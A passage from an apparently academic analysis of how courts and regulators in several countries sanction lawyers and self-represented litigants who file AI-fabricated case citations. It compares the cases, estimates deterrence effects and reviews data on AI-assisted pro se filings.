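Artigliere, a retired Florida judge, and Hamilton, a law professor, think the court in *Johnson* went too far. They compare it with two cases from the same spring and summer. In *In re Martin*, a bankruptcy lawyer filed a brief with fabricated quotations and authorities, then accepted responsibility and withdrew it. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, lawyers from two national firms filed a brief with about nine wrong citations. Michael Wilner, the retired judge handling the dispute, questioned two of them, and the lawyers removed those two and refiled the brief with the others.

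| Case | Errors | Response when caught | Sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Martin* | Invented authorities and quotations in one brief | Apologised and withdrew the brief | $5,500 fine, training for the lawyer and a senior partner |
| *Lacey* | About nine wrong citations, at least two to invented cases | Removed two, refiled the rest, later admitted everything | $31,100 from the firms, nothing against individuals |
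| *Johnson* | Five false citations in two motions | Admitted fault; the firm checked 2,400 other citations | Public reprimand, removal, referral, notice to all clients |

*Lacey* was arguably worse than *Johnson*. The lawyers missed a direct warning, Wilner admitted that the fake authorities had persuaded or at least intrigued him before he looked them up, and the client lost the motion because of her lawyers' conduct. Yet Wilner did not name the individual lawyers, because he found their apologies sincere.

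To narrow such gaps, Artigliere and Hamilton want judges to give high, medium or low scores, with reasons, under four headings:

- the harm done to the case and the court system
- each lawyer's own fault
- the speed and honesty of the correction
- the need for deterrence, including whether a narrower remedy would do

Low and medium scores would lead to a corrected filing, costs, a written admonition or training. Several high scores would justify removal, suspension from that court or a disciplinary referral. The test works well on *Lnu*, where the harm was small but the fault was serious and the dishonesty persistent, so it would support the suspension that the judges chose. It would also treat the partner in *Johnson* who used ChatGPT differently from the two colleagues who trusted him. The criticism of Manasco's order is strongest on this point, because nothing in the facts suggests that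 those two knew of the risk and ignored it.

Their argument from harm is weaker. They stress that the *Johnson* motions got the law right and only the citations wrong. Manasco had already answered this in a passage that Aycock adopted in *Withers*, calling it "a stroke of pure luck for these lawyers" that real cases supported their points. Reducing sanctions for such luck would also tempt lawyers who are confident of the law to let a chatbot supply the citations. Wilner's near miss supports her, since a lawyer who has not read the cases can't know whether the next fake will do harm.

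Artigliere and Hamilton also suggest that opponents could resolve many errors with a phone call. That saves money, but a private correction leaves no record for the next judge.

A harsher order followed *Johnson* within weeks. In *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security*, an Arizona magistrate judge cited *Johnson* when sanctioning a lawyer from Washington state over a brief that a contract lawyer had prepared. The magistrate judge removed the Washington lawyer from the case, struck the brief, and ordered her to write to three judges whose names appeared on fake opinions and to send the sanctions order to every judge in her other cases. A reviewing judge later changed those sanctions, so a list of severe first orders can give a wrong picture of the final penalties.

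Artigliere argues in a later article that a fine and a reprimand would devastate almost any lawyer and probably correct their behaviour. That is plausible for most lawyers, but according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, a lawyer in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* filed more false citations in his response to an order to explain the first ones. Wilson reoffended less than two months after apologising to Aycock in person. She had not yet paid a fine, because the sanctions order came almost five months after the hearing. Embarrassment in court did not deter her, but a prompt fine might have.

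## How do other countries punish lawyers for the same mistake?

American judges mostly fine careless lawyers, because Rule 11 allows it and because each side in a US lawsuit normally pays its own costs. In England, Canada, Australia and Singapore, the loser normally pays much of the winner's costs. Judges there already decide who pays at the end of most disputes, so they can easily order a careless lawyer to pay part of the costs. The sums are usually small, and judges leave most of the heavier punishment to the bodies that license lawyers.

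### England and Wales

The High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which decided two cases together, gives an unusually full account of which response suits which conduct. Sharp and a second judge, Johnson, went through what a court can do:

- Public admonition: hardly ever enough on its own.
- Wasted costs order, under which the lawyer personally pays expenses that the misconduct caused: available if the lawyer acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently, the other side incurred unnecessary costs as a result, and an order is just.
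- Referral to the regulator: likely to be appropriate whenever a lawyer puts false citations before a court, whether or not AI produced them.
- Contempt proceedings, with up to two years in prison: possible only if the lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true. Negligence is not enough.
- Referral to the police: for deliberate attempts to interfere with justice, an offence with a maximum sentence of life. The judges recalled a barrister who went to prison for 12 months, years before ChatGPT, for getting a fake authority put before a court.

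A court can also strike out a case, as another High Court judge did in May 2025 with the appeal of a struck-off solicitor who had cited 25 nonexistent cases.

This scale almost removes the lowest step. US judges often stop at a warning. They made disciplinary referrals in only 13 of the 43 sanctioned cases on Rodriguez's list, whereas Sharp and Johnson's approach would have led to referrals in nearly all of them. The enforcement pyramid begins with persuasion, but Sharp and Johnson in effect thought the profession had already been through that stage. They pointed out that regulators and professional bodies had been publishing guidance on AI since 2023 and that guidance alone had not worked.

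In the first case, the trainee barrister Sarah Forey cited five invented cases in a homeless man's claim for housing. When the council's solicitor asked about them, her side called them "cosmetic errors". She and the law centre each had to pay £2,000. According to Legal Futures, the judge also cut Forey's recoverable fee by £2,000 and the law centre's by £5,000, so the episode may have cost them £4,000 and £7,000 in total.

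Forey denied using AI and said the cases came from a list she had compiled herself. Sharp and Johnson thought she had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it in a signed statement, and that both would be contempt. They still decided not to start contempt proceedings because the facts would be hard to settle in a summary hearing, her training and supervision were in question, her regulator was already going to investigate, and she was very junior. They added that their leniency was not a precedent.

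The second case involved far more fake citations but fell well short of contempt. Abid Hussain, a solicitor in an £89.4 million claim against a Qatari bank, had relied on legal research done by his client. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and one fake decision was attributed to the judge who was reading it. The High Court took this as a sign that Hussain had not known the citations were fake, since a deliberate deception of that kind was bound to fail. It referred him to his regulator.

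Forey's case shows why routine referral matters. A week after the hearing at which she was ordered to pay, a county court judge learned that she had cited nonexistent cases in another claim. He accepted assurances from her and her head of chambers and did not refer her. The High Court knew of this only because she disclosed it.

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, received 42 reports of AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Society Gazette. Some concerned client confidentiality rather than citations. The law firm Pinsent Masons had reported itself over misleading letters to a court, according to Global Legal Post's *SRA issues AI hallucination warning after 42 reports of potential misuse* (2026). In August the SRA published a formal warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), which told solicitors that relying on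 an AI's output is no defence and that anyone who disregards the notice risks disciplinary action.

In *Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd v Abhishek Kumar* (2026), the first AI case to reach a disciplinary hearing, the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal imposed the heaviest professional penalty on an immigration lawyer registered in England as a foreign lawyer. Kumar had a criminal conviction for employing a man he knew had no right to work. In March 2026, while defending himself against the disciplinary charge over that conviction, he filed an AI-drafted answer with misleading citations. The tribunal picked out four authorities, all of which exist, but two had the wrong references and two did not support his argument. After the SRA pointed out the errors, he sent an email in April admitting that he had used AI, but he had used AI to write the email too, and it contained more false citations.

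The SRA did not allege dishonesty, but the tribunal struck him off, giving "very substantial weight" to the fact that he had repeated the conduct after a warning. It refused to treat the absence of a client as mitigation because he had stood to benefit from the false citations himself, and it found his medical evidence insufficient.

The tribunal said it would have struck him off for either charge alone. That statement did not affect the outcome, because the conviction was already enough, and the tribunal stressed that other panels would have to judge their own cases on the facts. A lawyer with a clean record might therefore not lose his licence for the same conduct.

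### Canada and Australia

Canadian judges began with modest costs orders. In *Zhang v. Chen* (2024), a family lawyer in British Columbia filed an application citing two cases that ChatGPT invented. The judge called this an abuse of process but refused to award special costs, which are meant partly to punish, because the lawyer had not intended to deceive. He ordered her to pay personally for the extra work she had caused.

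The court was almost as lenient at first in *Ko v. Li*. Jisuh Lee, who practised alone in Toronto, filed a written argument in 2025 that cited four cases. Three did not exist, and the fourth contradicted her argument. She told Justice Fred Myers that she had not used ChatGPT, then that her staff had, and then that a law student had written the document. Sookman (2025) reports that she admitted the errors, apologised and proposed steps to remedy them. According to Cook (2025), Myers imposed no penalty because press coverage had already made her notorious.

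Her account was false. Gazette.ie's *Canadian lawyer ‘misled court on AI use’* (2026) reports that she admitted to investigators from the Law Society of Ontario, which licenses the province's lawyers, that she had written the document herself and employed no student at the time. *From hallucination to indictment* (Escott, 2025) explains that Myers referred her to Ontario's attorney general for criminal contempt proceedings in December 2025. In July 2026 the Law Society Tribunal suspended her for six months and ordered her to pay C$10,000 in costs. The tribunal called her repeated dishonesty extremely serious but believed her remorse was sincere. It also took into account that she was near the end of her career and still faced the contempt case. Law Times' *‘Out of character’* adds that she had no disciplinary record in 30 years.

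US courts also give credit for candour, and *Ko v. Li* shows a weakness in that approach. A judge who reduces a penalty for an honest explanation usually has only the lawyer's word that it is true, whereas a regulator can ask for employment records. If the matter had ended with Myers's first decision, Lee would have avoided any formal penalty by lying.

Suspension is still a rough measure of fault. Kumar lost his registration although the SRA had not alleged dishonesty, while Lee lost six months of practice for lying to a judge and her regulator. Kumar's conviction explains some of the difference. Costs orders are no better a guide, because they mostly reflect the other side's expenses. Sud.ua's *Canadian Lawyer Fined $31,000 for Fabricated AI Court Precedents* reports that the Ontario tribunal ordered Shahr'yar Mazaheri, a suspended lawyer representing himself, to pay C$31,150 over fabricated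 citations, three times what Lee paid.

Australian courts combine the two approaches. In *JNE24 v Minister for Immigration and Citizenship* (2025), a judge ordered a lawyer who had cited fictitious cases to pay about A$8,400 of the government's costs himself and referred him to the regulator in Western Australia.

The state of Victoria has used a penalty that is largely missing from the US record. In July 2024 a solicitor there gave a family court judge a list of invented cases, and in August 2025 the Victorian Legal Services Board changed the terms of his licence. He may no longer run his own practice or handle clients' money. For two years he must work as a supervised employee, and he and his supervisor must both report to the board every quarter. Supervision addresses the likely cause of the error, which is that nobody was checking his work, and he can still earn a living. The penalty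 is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite recommend for someone who breaks a rule through incompetence, although he also loses his business.

### Singapore

The Singapore High Court's *Tajudin bin Gulam Rasul and another v Suriaya bte Haja Mohideen* (2025) led to one of the smallest penalties anywhere. A lawyer cited one invented case, and his opponent told him it could not be found. He filed new submissions with a real case in its place and blamed a typographical error. Under questioning, he admitted the original case did not exist. At a later hearing, he called it a "placeholder" and said a junior colleague would have run the work through an AI app. Assistant Registrar Tan Yu Qing ordered him to pay S$800, about US$620.

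She applied the same three conditions that English courts apply to wasted costs. She reasoned that because the main purpose is to compensate the opponent, a court faced with grave misconduct should start disciplinary action rather than order the lawyer to pay more. This gives lawyers a good reason to check again after filing, because one who corrects a fake before the other side has spent anything owes nothing. But a lawyer may also pay little for a fake that the opponent overlooks and the judge catches.

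In *Tan Hai Peng Micheal and another v Tan Cheong Joo and another* (2026), the Singapore High Court went beyond compensation. Goh Peck San had signed closing submissions that cited two invented cases. Another solicitor, Amarjit Singh Sidhu, had drafted the submissions and said that a former paralegal had supplied the cases. Both sides agreed that the solicitors should pay S$1,500 between them, and the solicitors asked to settle the matter privately. Justice Mohan rejected both the agreed sum and the private settlement, and ordered each solicitor to pay S$5,000. He also rejected Sidhu's offer to pay Goh's share, because that would weaken the deterrent, and barred them from passing any of the cost on to their clients.

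Mohan accepted that the two men had not tried to evade responsibility, yet each paid six times as much as the evasive lawyer in *Tajudin*. He justified this mainly on the ground that their fake cases concerned the central question at trial, who had to prove that the lender was exempt from moneylending rules, while the one in *Tajudin* concerned a side issue. His reasoning gives potential harm more weight, and candour less, than US decisions seem to. The S$10,000 was part of the S$180,000 that the winners recovered in total, so the order made the lawyers pay that sum instead of their losing clients. It worked more like a fine that protects clients than like extra compensation for the other side.

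### Abuse of process, lost claims and newspaper apologies

Some courts can penalise a false citation only if they find that someone abused the process. In Italy, judges can penalise a party who litigates in bad faith or with gross negligence. A court in Florence declined to do so in March 2025, although a lawyer had cited nonexistent supreme court rulings that a colleague had got from ChatGPT. The citations only supported an argument that the client had made from the start, and the opponent had not proved any harm. Six months later, a court in Turin found abuse in an AI-assisted filing full of irrelevant citations. It ordered the litigant, rather than the lawyer, to pay €500 to each opponent and €500 to a public fund.

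Past rulings are generally less binding in civil-law systems than in England or Singapore, so an invented one may be less likely to decide a case. This helps explain why the Florence court imposed no penalty. But civil-law courts do sometimes punish lawyers, as when the Brazilian electoral court fined one in 2023 for litigating in bad faith.

Clients can also suffer for their lawyer's error in Israel. Charlotin's database lists two decisions from January 2026 in which a lawyer had cited one invented case. A Nazareth court denied legal costs to the winning side, and 11 days later a Tel Aviv court dismissed a claim. Mohan's ban on passing costs to clients is better aimed, because it leaves the penalty with the person who could have prevented the mistake.

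An East African court went further than any of these without waiting for a regulator. According to The Law Platform's *Lawyer suspended for six months for citing AI-generated ghost cases*, the court suspended an advocate for six months and ordered him to publish a signed apology in a daily newspaper, in English and Swahili. If he does not publish it, the suspension increases by a month.

| Case | Money | Heaviest step | Main reasons | Professional discipline |
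| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Ayinde* (England, 2025) | £2,000 each, plus reduced fees | Referral, with contempt considered | Five fake cases and no credible explanation | Barrister and solicitor both referred |
| Hussain's case (England, 2025) | Costs left for later | Referral | Relied on his client's research, honestly | Referred, after reporting himself |
| *Kumar* (England, 2026) | None, as he could not pay | Struck off | Repeated after a warning; also a conviction | The tribunal's own penalty |
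| *Ko v. Li* (Canada, 2025–26) | C$10,000 in costs | Six-month suspension | Lied to the judge and the regulator | Suspended, with contempt case pending in July 2026 |
| *JNE24* (Australia, 2025) | About A$8,400 | Referral | Fictitious cases, unchecked | Referred |
| Victorian solicitor (Australia, 2024–25) | – | Restricted licence | List of invented cases | Two years' supervised work |
| *Tajudin* (Singapore, 2025) | S$800 | Personal costs order | One fake case on a side issue, played down | None ordered |
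| *Tan* (Singapore, 2026) | S$5,000 each | Personal costs order | Two fake cases on the central issue, admitted | Warning that future cases may lead to it |
| Turin (Italy, 2025) | €500 per opponent, €500 to a public fund | Penalty on the litigant | Abuse of process | None ordered |

### Which approach deters most?

Nobody has measured how many lawyers in these countries file unchecked citations, so we can't tell from the size of the penalties which system works best. Singapore's increase from S$800 to S$5,000 doesn't mean the smaller sum had failed, because Goh filed his submissions on 7 July 2025, more than three weeks before the first order.

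In the worked example from the discussion of deterrence, a lawyer saves $900 by skipping the check, and one unchecked filing in five contains a fake. Even if opponents caught every fake, an S$800 order would cost that lawyer an average of about $125 per unchecked filing, and an S$5,000 order about $780. By this rough estimate, neither order alone makes checking worthwhile, so most of the deterrence in Singapore must come from bad publicity and the threat of discipline.

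Suspension can deter a calculating lawyer even when detection is poor, but only if discipline reliably follows detection. If courts and opponents catch only 10% of fakes, the penalty has to exceed $45,000, which is what a lawyer earning $90,000 a year would lose in a six-month suspension. In England, it is still uncertain whether discipline will reliably follow. There were 42 reports in a year, but the only contested tribunal decision so far concerned a man who would have lost his registration anyway.

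Costs orders may do more to help catch fake citations than to make the punishment harsher. An opponent who expects to recover the expense of looking up citations has more reason to check them, and opponents found the fakes in *Ayinde* and both Singapore cases. The incentive is weak, since compensation at best covers the time spent, and the opponents might have checked anyway.

Costs orders are also quicker than suspensions or restrictions. The lawyer in *Tajudin* had to pay two months after filing, and Forey had to pay two months after the council first questioned the cases she cited. Lee was suspended 14 months after her false citations came to light, and the Victorian restriction came 13 months after the hearing.

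## How should people without a licence be treated?

Judges can't suspend people who represent themselves or make them practise under supervision, so they can only use what they can order in the case itself. They usually choose the mildest option. In the January 2026 sample from Charlotin's database, judges warned half of the 30 self-represented litigants and made only two pay anything. According to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026), New York state judges dealt with false material in at least 13 cases in a year. Six of those cases involved people without lawyers, none of whom had to pay a large fine.

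When lay people do have to pay, the sums are often small. Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026) describes Oscar Brownfield, a substitute teacher and wrestling coach in Oklahoma who sued his school district over losing his job and cited fictitious cases in a motion. The district asked for $7,000, but a magistrate judge fined him $500. He had already spent $1,800 on a course about hallucinations and ethical AI. His claim was still heading for trial.

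California's appeal judges have become stricter. In September 2025 one panel declined to sanction a litigant but warned that others "may not be so fortunate", as quoted in *No AI sanctions here* (2025). In August 2026 another panel ordered a husband and wife to pay their opponents' legal fees for the appeal, according to California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026). Because these were different litigants, the judges had in effect moved up an enforcement pyramid against the public as a whole, and someone who had never heard the earlier warnings could start near the top.

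### Kimmel, Panas and Laprade

Paul Kimmel represented himself as the defendant in *Lothamer Tax Resolution v. Kimmel* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, and argued that Lothamer had retaliated against him as a whistleblower. In August 2025 Lothamer's lawyers pointed out inaccurate citations in one of his filings. Judge Hala Jarbou found that much of the authority he cited was misdescribed or fictitious, and put him "on notice" that further such citations could bring sanctions. By November he had filed two more papers containing a total of 29 false citations. Jarbou listed each error and ordered him to explain.

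Kimmel denied using AI. He said he had put quotation marks around his own words for emphasis, and that one invented case was a "ghost citation" that had appeared during formatting. In his explanation, he also twice cited a real case for a point about Rule 11 that it does not make. Jarbou saw no need to decide whether he had used AI, because inventing the citations himself would have been worse. Twelve days after ordering him to explain, she fined him $100 for each false citation, $2,900 in total. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant* reproduces her warning that the rate would double each time she had to address the problem again.

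Few sanctions follow the enforcement pyramid as closely as Kimmel's. He had a warning before any penalty, and he knows that the same 29 errors would bring a fine of $5,800 the next time and $11,600 the time after. But the number of false citations is a crude measure of fault. Eight of the 27 items on Jarbou's list are real cases that Kimmel misdescribed, and a lay person will find a misdescription harder to notice than a case that does not exist. Kimmel's fine was also larger than the $2,000 median fine in the lawyers' cases that Rodriguez collected.

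Thomas Panas, who represented himself in the California Court of Appeal case *Sheerer v. Panas* (2026), made similar errors. His former wife, Anna Sheerer, had appealed against a child support order that left out his bonuses. Panas filed a brief that cited at least two nonexistent cases and misquoted real ones. When Sheerer asked the court to strike it out, he admitted that he had used an AI tool and had not checked the result. The judges held him to the same standard as a lawyer and disregarded the entire brief. They published this part of their opinion as a warning to other self-represented litigants, but did not fine him because he had admitted the error and a fine would not be in the children's interests.

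Panas had declared a salary of $19,640 a month, while Sheerer was out of work. Panas could probably have paid a modest fine without affecting the children, so the judges' reason for sparing him is not very convincing.

In Quebec, Jean Laprade was also candid but had to pay C$5,000. Arbitrators in Paris had ordered him to pay about C$2.7 million in a dispute over an aircraft, according to the Canadian news site CKOM, and his opponents asked the Quebec Superior Court to recognise the award. *Use Of Generative AI In Court* (Kashdaran, 2025) reports that Laprade, who was 74, lost his lawyers shortly before the hearing, so he prepared his defence with AI. His opponents found eight false or irrelevant references. He expressed regret and said he could not have prepared his case adequately without AI.

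Justice Morin relied on a Quebec rule that lets judges punish substantial breaches of procedure by making one party pay another. Petit (2025) explains in *AI in the Courtroom* that Morin considered citing fictitious authorities a serious breach, whether intentional or simply negligent, and wanted the sum to deter others.

The amount Laprade had to pay is hard to defend. Petit lists a British Columbia litigant without a lawyer who paid C$200 over partly invented quotations, and a lawyer in Canada's Federal Court who personally paid C$100 for citing nonexistent decisions without disclosing that AI had produced them. Those orders were mainly meant to compensate, which explains the gap, but it is odd for a lay person to pay fifty times as much as a lawyer. The Quebec court had published a notice in October 2023 telling lawyers and the public to check AI output against reliable sources, but Laprade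 may never have seen it.

### Losing the case instead of paying

A lay litigant can also lose the case. Steve and Melissa Wilcox appealed against a judgment in a dispute with a contractor, and their brief relied on 14 fabricated cases. The Indiana Lawyer's *AI use by pro se litigants presents challenges for courts* reports that the Indiana Court of Appeals imposed no sanction, but said the brief was too incoherent to review, treated every issue in it as waived, and upheld the judgment. That may have cost the couple far more than a fine. The Arizona Court of Appeals case *Dineen Shibata v. Kotchka* ended the same way.

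A court that ignores a fake case is not really punishing the litigant, because no litigant is entitled to rely on law that does not exist. The effect still depends on which side filed it. The Wilcoxes had to show that the trial judge was wrong, so they lost when the court disregarded their brief. Panas was defending a ruling in his favour, and the California judges examined the merits without his brief before deciding against him.

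### How many lay people use AI to sue?

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For nearly two decades, about 11% involved a self-represented party. The share rose to 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year and 16.8% in 2025. There were 41,490 such cases in 2025, compared with an average of 23,210 a year up to 2022. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs. It was concentrated in types of case that mainly require telling a clear story, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and was almost absent from fields such as patents.

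FindLaw's figure of 158% more docket entries also came from the study. That figure is per court, for the first 180 days of a case. Entries per case rose by 38%, so most of the increase came from the larger number of cases.

Shah and Levy then ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample included complaints written by lawyers. Shah and Levy say they can't show that AI caused the rise in self-representation, because everyone gained access to the tools at the same time. They still call the rise "technology-driven" in their conclusion.

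Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* also cites other causes. Household debt was rising, and people who fall behind get sued and can't afford lawyers. That would produce more self-represented defendants, but their number fell from an average of 4,650 a year to 3,896, while the number of self-represented plaintiffs almost doubled. The response also cites federal agencies' cuts to consumer and civil rights enforcement in 2025, which left people to bring their own cases. This could explain part of that year's jump, the largest in the series, but the share had already risen sharply in 2024.

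The detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which suggests that it did not inflate the figures much, though the critic's doubts about AI detectors are reasonable in general. It may also have missed AI text that people had rewritten. AI has therefore probably contributed to the surge, but nobody can say how much.

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson studied what happened to self-represented plaintiffs who used AI. He collected 12,842 of their complaints in civil rights and other statutory cases and scored each on three signs of AI writing: even sentence lengths, words that chatbots often use, and a varied vocabulary. Some human writing also scores highly, so he counted only the increase in the share of high-scoring complaints compared with the period before ChatGPT. Among complaints that did not use a standard court form, the increase was 13.9 percentage points.

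The flagged complaints had a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words, against 4.4 for the others filed since ChatGPT's release, but they did no better in court. Among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the others. Plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged cases that reached a clear judgment and 8.4% of the rest, but the 6.4% is only about three wins in 47 cases, too few to tell whether AI helped or harmed their chances. People with weaker claims may also be more likely to use AI.

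Across all self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, Shah and Levy found little change in outcomes. The Georgetown critic notes that outright losses fell by six percentage points and settlements rose by three. But dismissals also rose by three points, so half of the apparent improvement was cases lost by dismissal instead. The number of settlements still more than doubled, from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter. Some people with AI-written papers probably have claims worth settling, and a court that drove them away would do real harm.

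In Cohen-Sasson's sample, about 79% of the flagged complaints came from plaintiffs who had not appeared in it before, compared with 70% of the others, so penalties that increase with each lawsuit would affect few of them. Only 27% of the flagged plaintiffs had a fee waiver, which lets people who can't afford the $405 federal filing fee sue without paying it in advance. Many of the rest could presumably pay a modest fine. State courts may be different. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, cite estimates that about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed there each year involve someone without a lawyer, and that such people tend to have low incomes.

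### The same duty, or a lighter one?

The first argument for equal treatment is that the harm is the same. A judge wastes as much time searching for a nonexistent case cited by a teacher as for one cited by a lawyer, and the opponent pays for the same search. In *Sheerer*, the California Court of Appeal repeated an older warning that special treatment for self-represented litigants would lead to a "quagmire" and be unfair to other parties. Leniency also leaves other people with the expense. If the school district's estimate in Brownfield's case was accurate, it absorbed $6,500 of the cost of his mistake.

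Equal harm is a good reason to order equal compensation, but punishment should also depend on fault. Lou and Shin argue that lay people are more likely to get false answers from a chatbot because they leave out relevant facts, bury others and accept popular myths about the law. They also argue that lay people are less able to recognise the errors. Most of the research they cite used older models, but the point about recognising errors should hold longer, since a lay reader can't easily tell a plausible legal argument from a sound one, however good the model.

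Lack of training is a better excuse for some errors than for others. Anyone who can use a chatbot can also look up a case name and search the text for a quotation. Opening each case would have exposed 19 of the 27 items on Kimmel's list. Working out whether a real decision supports an argument takes legal skill, so a lay person who gets that wrong deserves more patience than a lawyer. Rule 11 requires only an inquiry that is reasonable in the circumstances. US judges already read self-represented litigants' papers more generously than lawyers' papers, which can make up for clumsy drafting but not for citing a case that does not exist.

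Not having a paid database is a weaker excuse than it used to be, because CourtListener is free. It doesn't cover everything, so a litigant might not find a genuine case there. The safe response is to leave that case out.

The strongest reason for treating lawyers more harshly than lay litigants is their licence. It lets them earn money from work that others may not do, and it leads judges to trust them more. A lawyer who files invented cases abuses that trust. Judges have less reason to rely on a lay litigant's citations without checking them, so a fake one is probably less likely to end up in a ruling.

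Frank Emmert, a law professor at Indiana University, worries that if courts only give warnings, lay litigants have little to lose by citing fake cases. In The Indiana Lawyer, he describes a litigant who wins if nobody notices the fakes and is merely told off if somebody does. This is a real danger with people who know the cases may be fake, but less of one with people who believe they are genuine. A judge can rarely tell the two groups apart the first time. A warning solves much of this problem, because a litigant who has received one can no longer claim ignorance.

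### Fines that fit the person

A fine that is minor for one litigant can ruin another. The table shows how heavy Kimmel's $2,900 would be at three incomes, with a fine of five days' income for comparison. The highest income is Panas's declared salary.

| Annual income | $2,900 in days of income | Fine of five days' income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20,000 | 53 | $274 |
| $60,000 | 18 | $822 |
| $235,680 | 4.5 | $3,228 |

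Finland's speeding fines rise with income, and Kaila's calculations suggest that they burden poor drivers less than a fixed fine with the same overall effect. US judges can also take income into account to some extent, because Rule 11 limits a sanction to what is enough to deter, which depends partly on what a person can afford. They do not always do so. According to Mealey's *Judge Won’t Reconsider Sanctions For Pro Se Plaintiffs’ Misuse Of AI* (2026), a federal judge in Michigan refused to reconsider $600 in sanctions on a mother and son with limited means, whom the court had already warned.

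Judges would need reliable information about income. People who apply for a fee waiver already declare their finances under penalty of perjury, and anyone else who wanted a smaller fine could do the same. Such declarations can mislead even without dishonesty. In March 2024 Panas declared average bonuses of $25,925 a month. In May he declared $2,160, and the appeal judges noticed that this is the first figure divided by 12. A fine based on his salary and bonuses would have been twice as large in March as in May. For a first fine of a few hundred dollars, three or four income bands would probably be accurate enough.

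Judges sometimes consider blocking further filings until a litigant pays an overdue fine. A rich person could then pay and continue, but a poor person's case would end for lack of money, whatever its merits.

### Restrictions on filing

In *Evans v. Robertson* (2025), a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan imposed a sanction that placed almost no burden on the litigants. Neither Sybrena Evans nor the defendant, who used the alias Danielle Robertson, had a lawyer. The judge warned them about fictitious citations and ordered them to state in writing that they had personally checked each citation. Evans then filed three more papers containing fake citations, and Robertson filed four.

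Judge Judith Levy kept the seven papers out of the case and withdrew both women's right to file electronically in that lawsuit, so they had to post their documents or deliver them by hand. She hoped this would make them more careful. She imposed no fine but threatened to charge them $100 for each future brief with fictitious citations. Both women received the same sanction, although Robertson had taken full responsibility and Evans had offered explanations that the judge did not believe. A lighter restriction for Robertson would have given other litigants a reason to be honest.

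Having to mail a brief may give a careless person time to reread it, but it doesn't help them check citations, and it is harder on people who are disabled or live far from a court. An order to file a copy of every cited case would deal with the problem more directly. In 2025 a judge of the Federal Court of Canada told a defendant to produce a copy of one decision he had cited, and to explain any use of AI, before the court decided whether to remove his papers. Someone who has to look up and copy each case will discover that one does not exist before their opponent does. The burden is small if the cases are on a free website.

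Some litigants persist despite sanctions. In July 2026 a federal judge in Ann Arbor, Michigan, struck out four filings by self-represented litigants who had already received repeated warnings and earlier sanctions, according to Mealey's *Judge Strikes 4 Filings After Repeated Errors, ‘Factitious Citations’* (2026). Dismissal is easier to justify at that stage, but it remains a poor first response because it punishes a person with a strong claim far more than one with a hopeless claim.

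### Warning people before they file

Courts could warn self-represented litigants about fake citations before the first one appears, since a later warning doesn't help the opponent who has already had to look for the case. US federal courts publish standard complaint forms for these litigants, and a warning there would reach many of the plaintiffs behind the recent surge. But it would miss those who use a chatbot to write a complaint without the form. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, signs of AI writing increased by only 4.3 percentage points among complaints on court forms, compared with 13.9 points among the others, though AI text is also harder to spot in a form. A warning on the electronic filing page and in the clerk's first letter would reach more of these plaintiffs.

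A notice would be more useful if it warned litigants in one sentence that a chatbot can invent a case, named a free website where they can look up each case, and told them to delete any they can't find, rather than only stating that they are responsible for their filings. It could also give the fine for ignoring the notice. A judge could then fairly treat a second lapse as reckless.

No one seems to have tested whether such warnings work in court. The Czech experiment with clearer payment notices is encouraging, but both women in *Evans* ignored a direct order to check, so expectations should be modest. A notice should help people who don't know the risk more than those who are in a hurry or don't care.

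The usual objection to giving everyone a warning first is that the same person can get a new warning from each judge. This hardly matters for most lay litigants, because they will not return to court. It matters for the few who file lawsuit after lawsuit, but searching earlier rulings by name would identify many of them.

### Lay users outside the courts

Regulators and tribunals seem to punish lay people less than courts do, though there is little evidence. Petit describes a 191-page submission to Quebec's building regulator that contained many nonexistent references. Its author eventually admitted using ChatGPT. The commissioner complained about the extra work and called for rules on AI, but Petit mentions no penalty.

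A Quebec landlord relied on ChatGPT's translations of the province's civil code, which distorted its meaning. The housing tribunal dismissed his application but did not find his conduct abusive or penalise him, because he had acted in good faith. In another case, a man said that after consulting Google and ChatGPT he had believed he had to answer investigators' questions. The judge still admitted his statement as evidence, because the investigators had clearly told him he could stay silent.

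Compensation can be appropriate even when neither side has a lawyer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded C$1,000 to a self-represented party for the time spent dealing with irrelevant AI-generated arguments and documents from another self-represented party. A rule that covered only lawyers' fees would have given that person nothing, because they had no legal bill.

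## When should supervisors, firms, helpers and toolmakers pay?

A self-represented litigant often has nobody to check a chatbot's output before it reaches the court. A lawyer's filing may pass through a junior who drafts it, a supervisor who approves it and a local lawyer who signs it, and any of them could catch an invented case by looking it up. The threat of a penalty might make them check, but it might also make them refuse the work.

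The law professor Reinier Kraakman gave the standard analysis of this problem. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should punish people who did not commit the misconduct, and gained little from it, but might have prevented it. He concentrated on people who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, as an accountant can by refusing to certify false accounts. He called their liability gatekeeper liability, and thought it likely to succeed only if:

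- the misconduct is serious and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter it
- gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to stop it
- they can stop it reliably, even if the wrongdoer would rather go to someone else
- the law can induce them to detect it at reasonable cost

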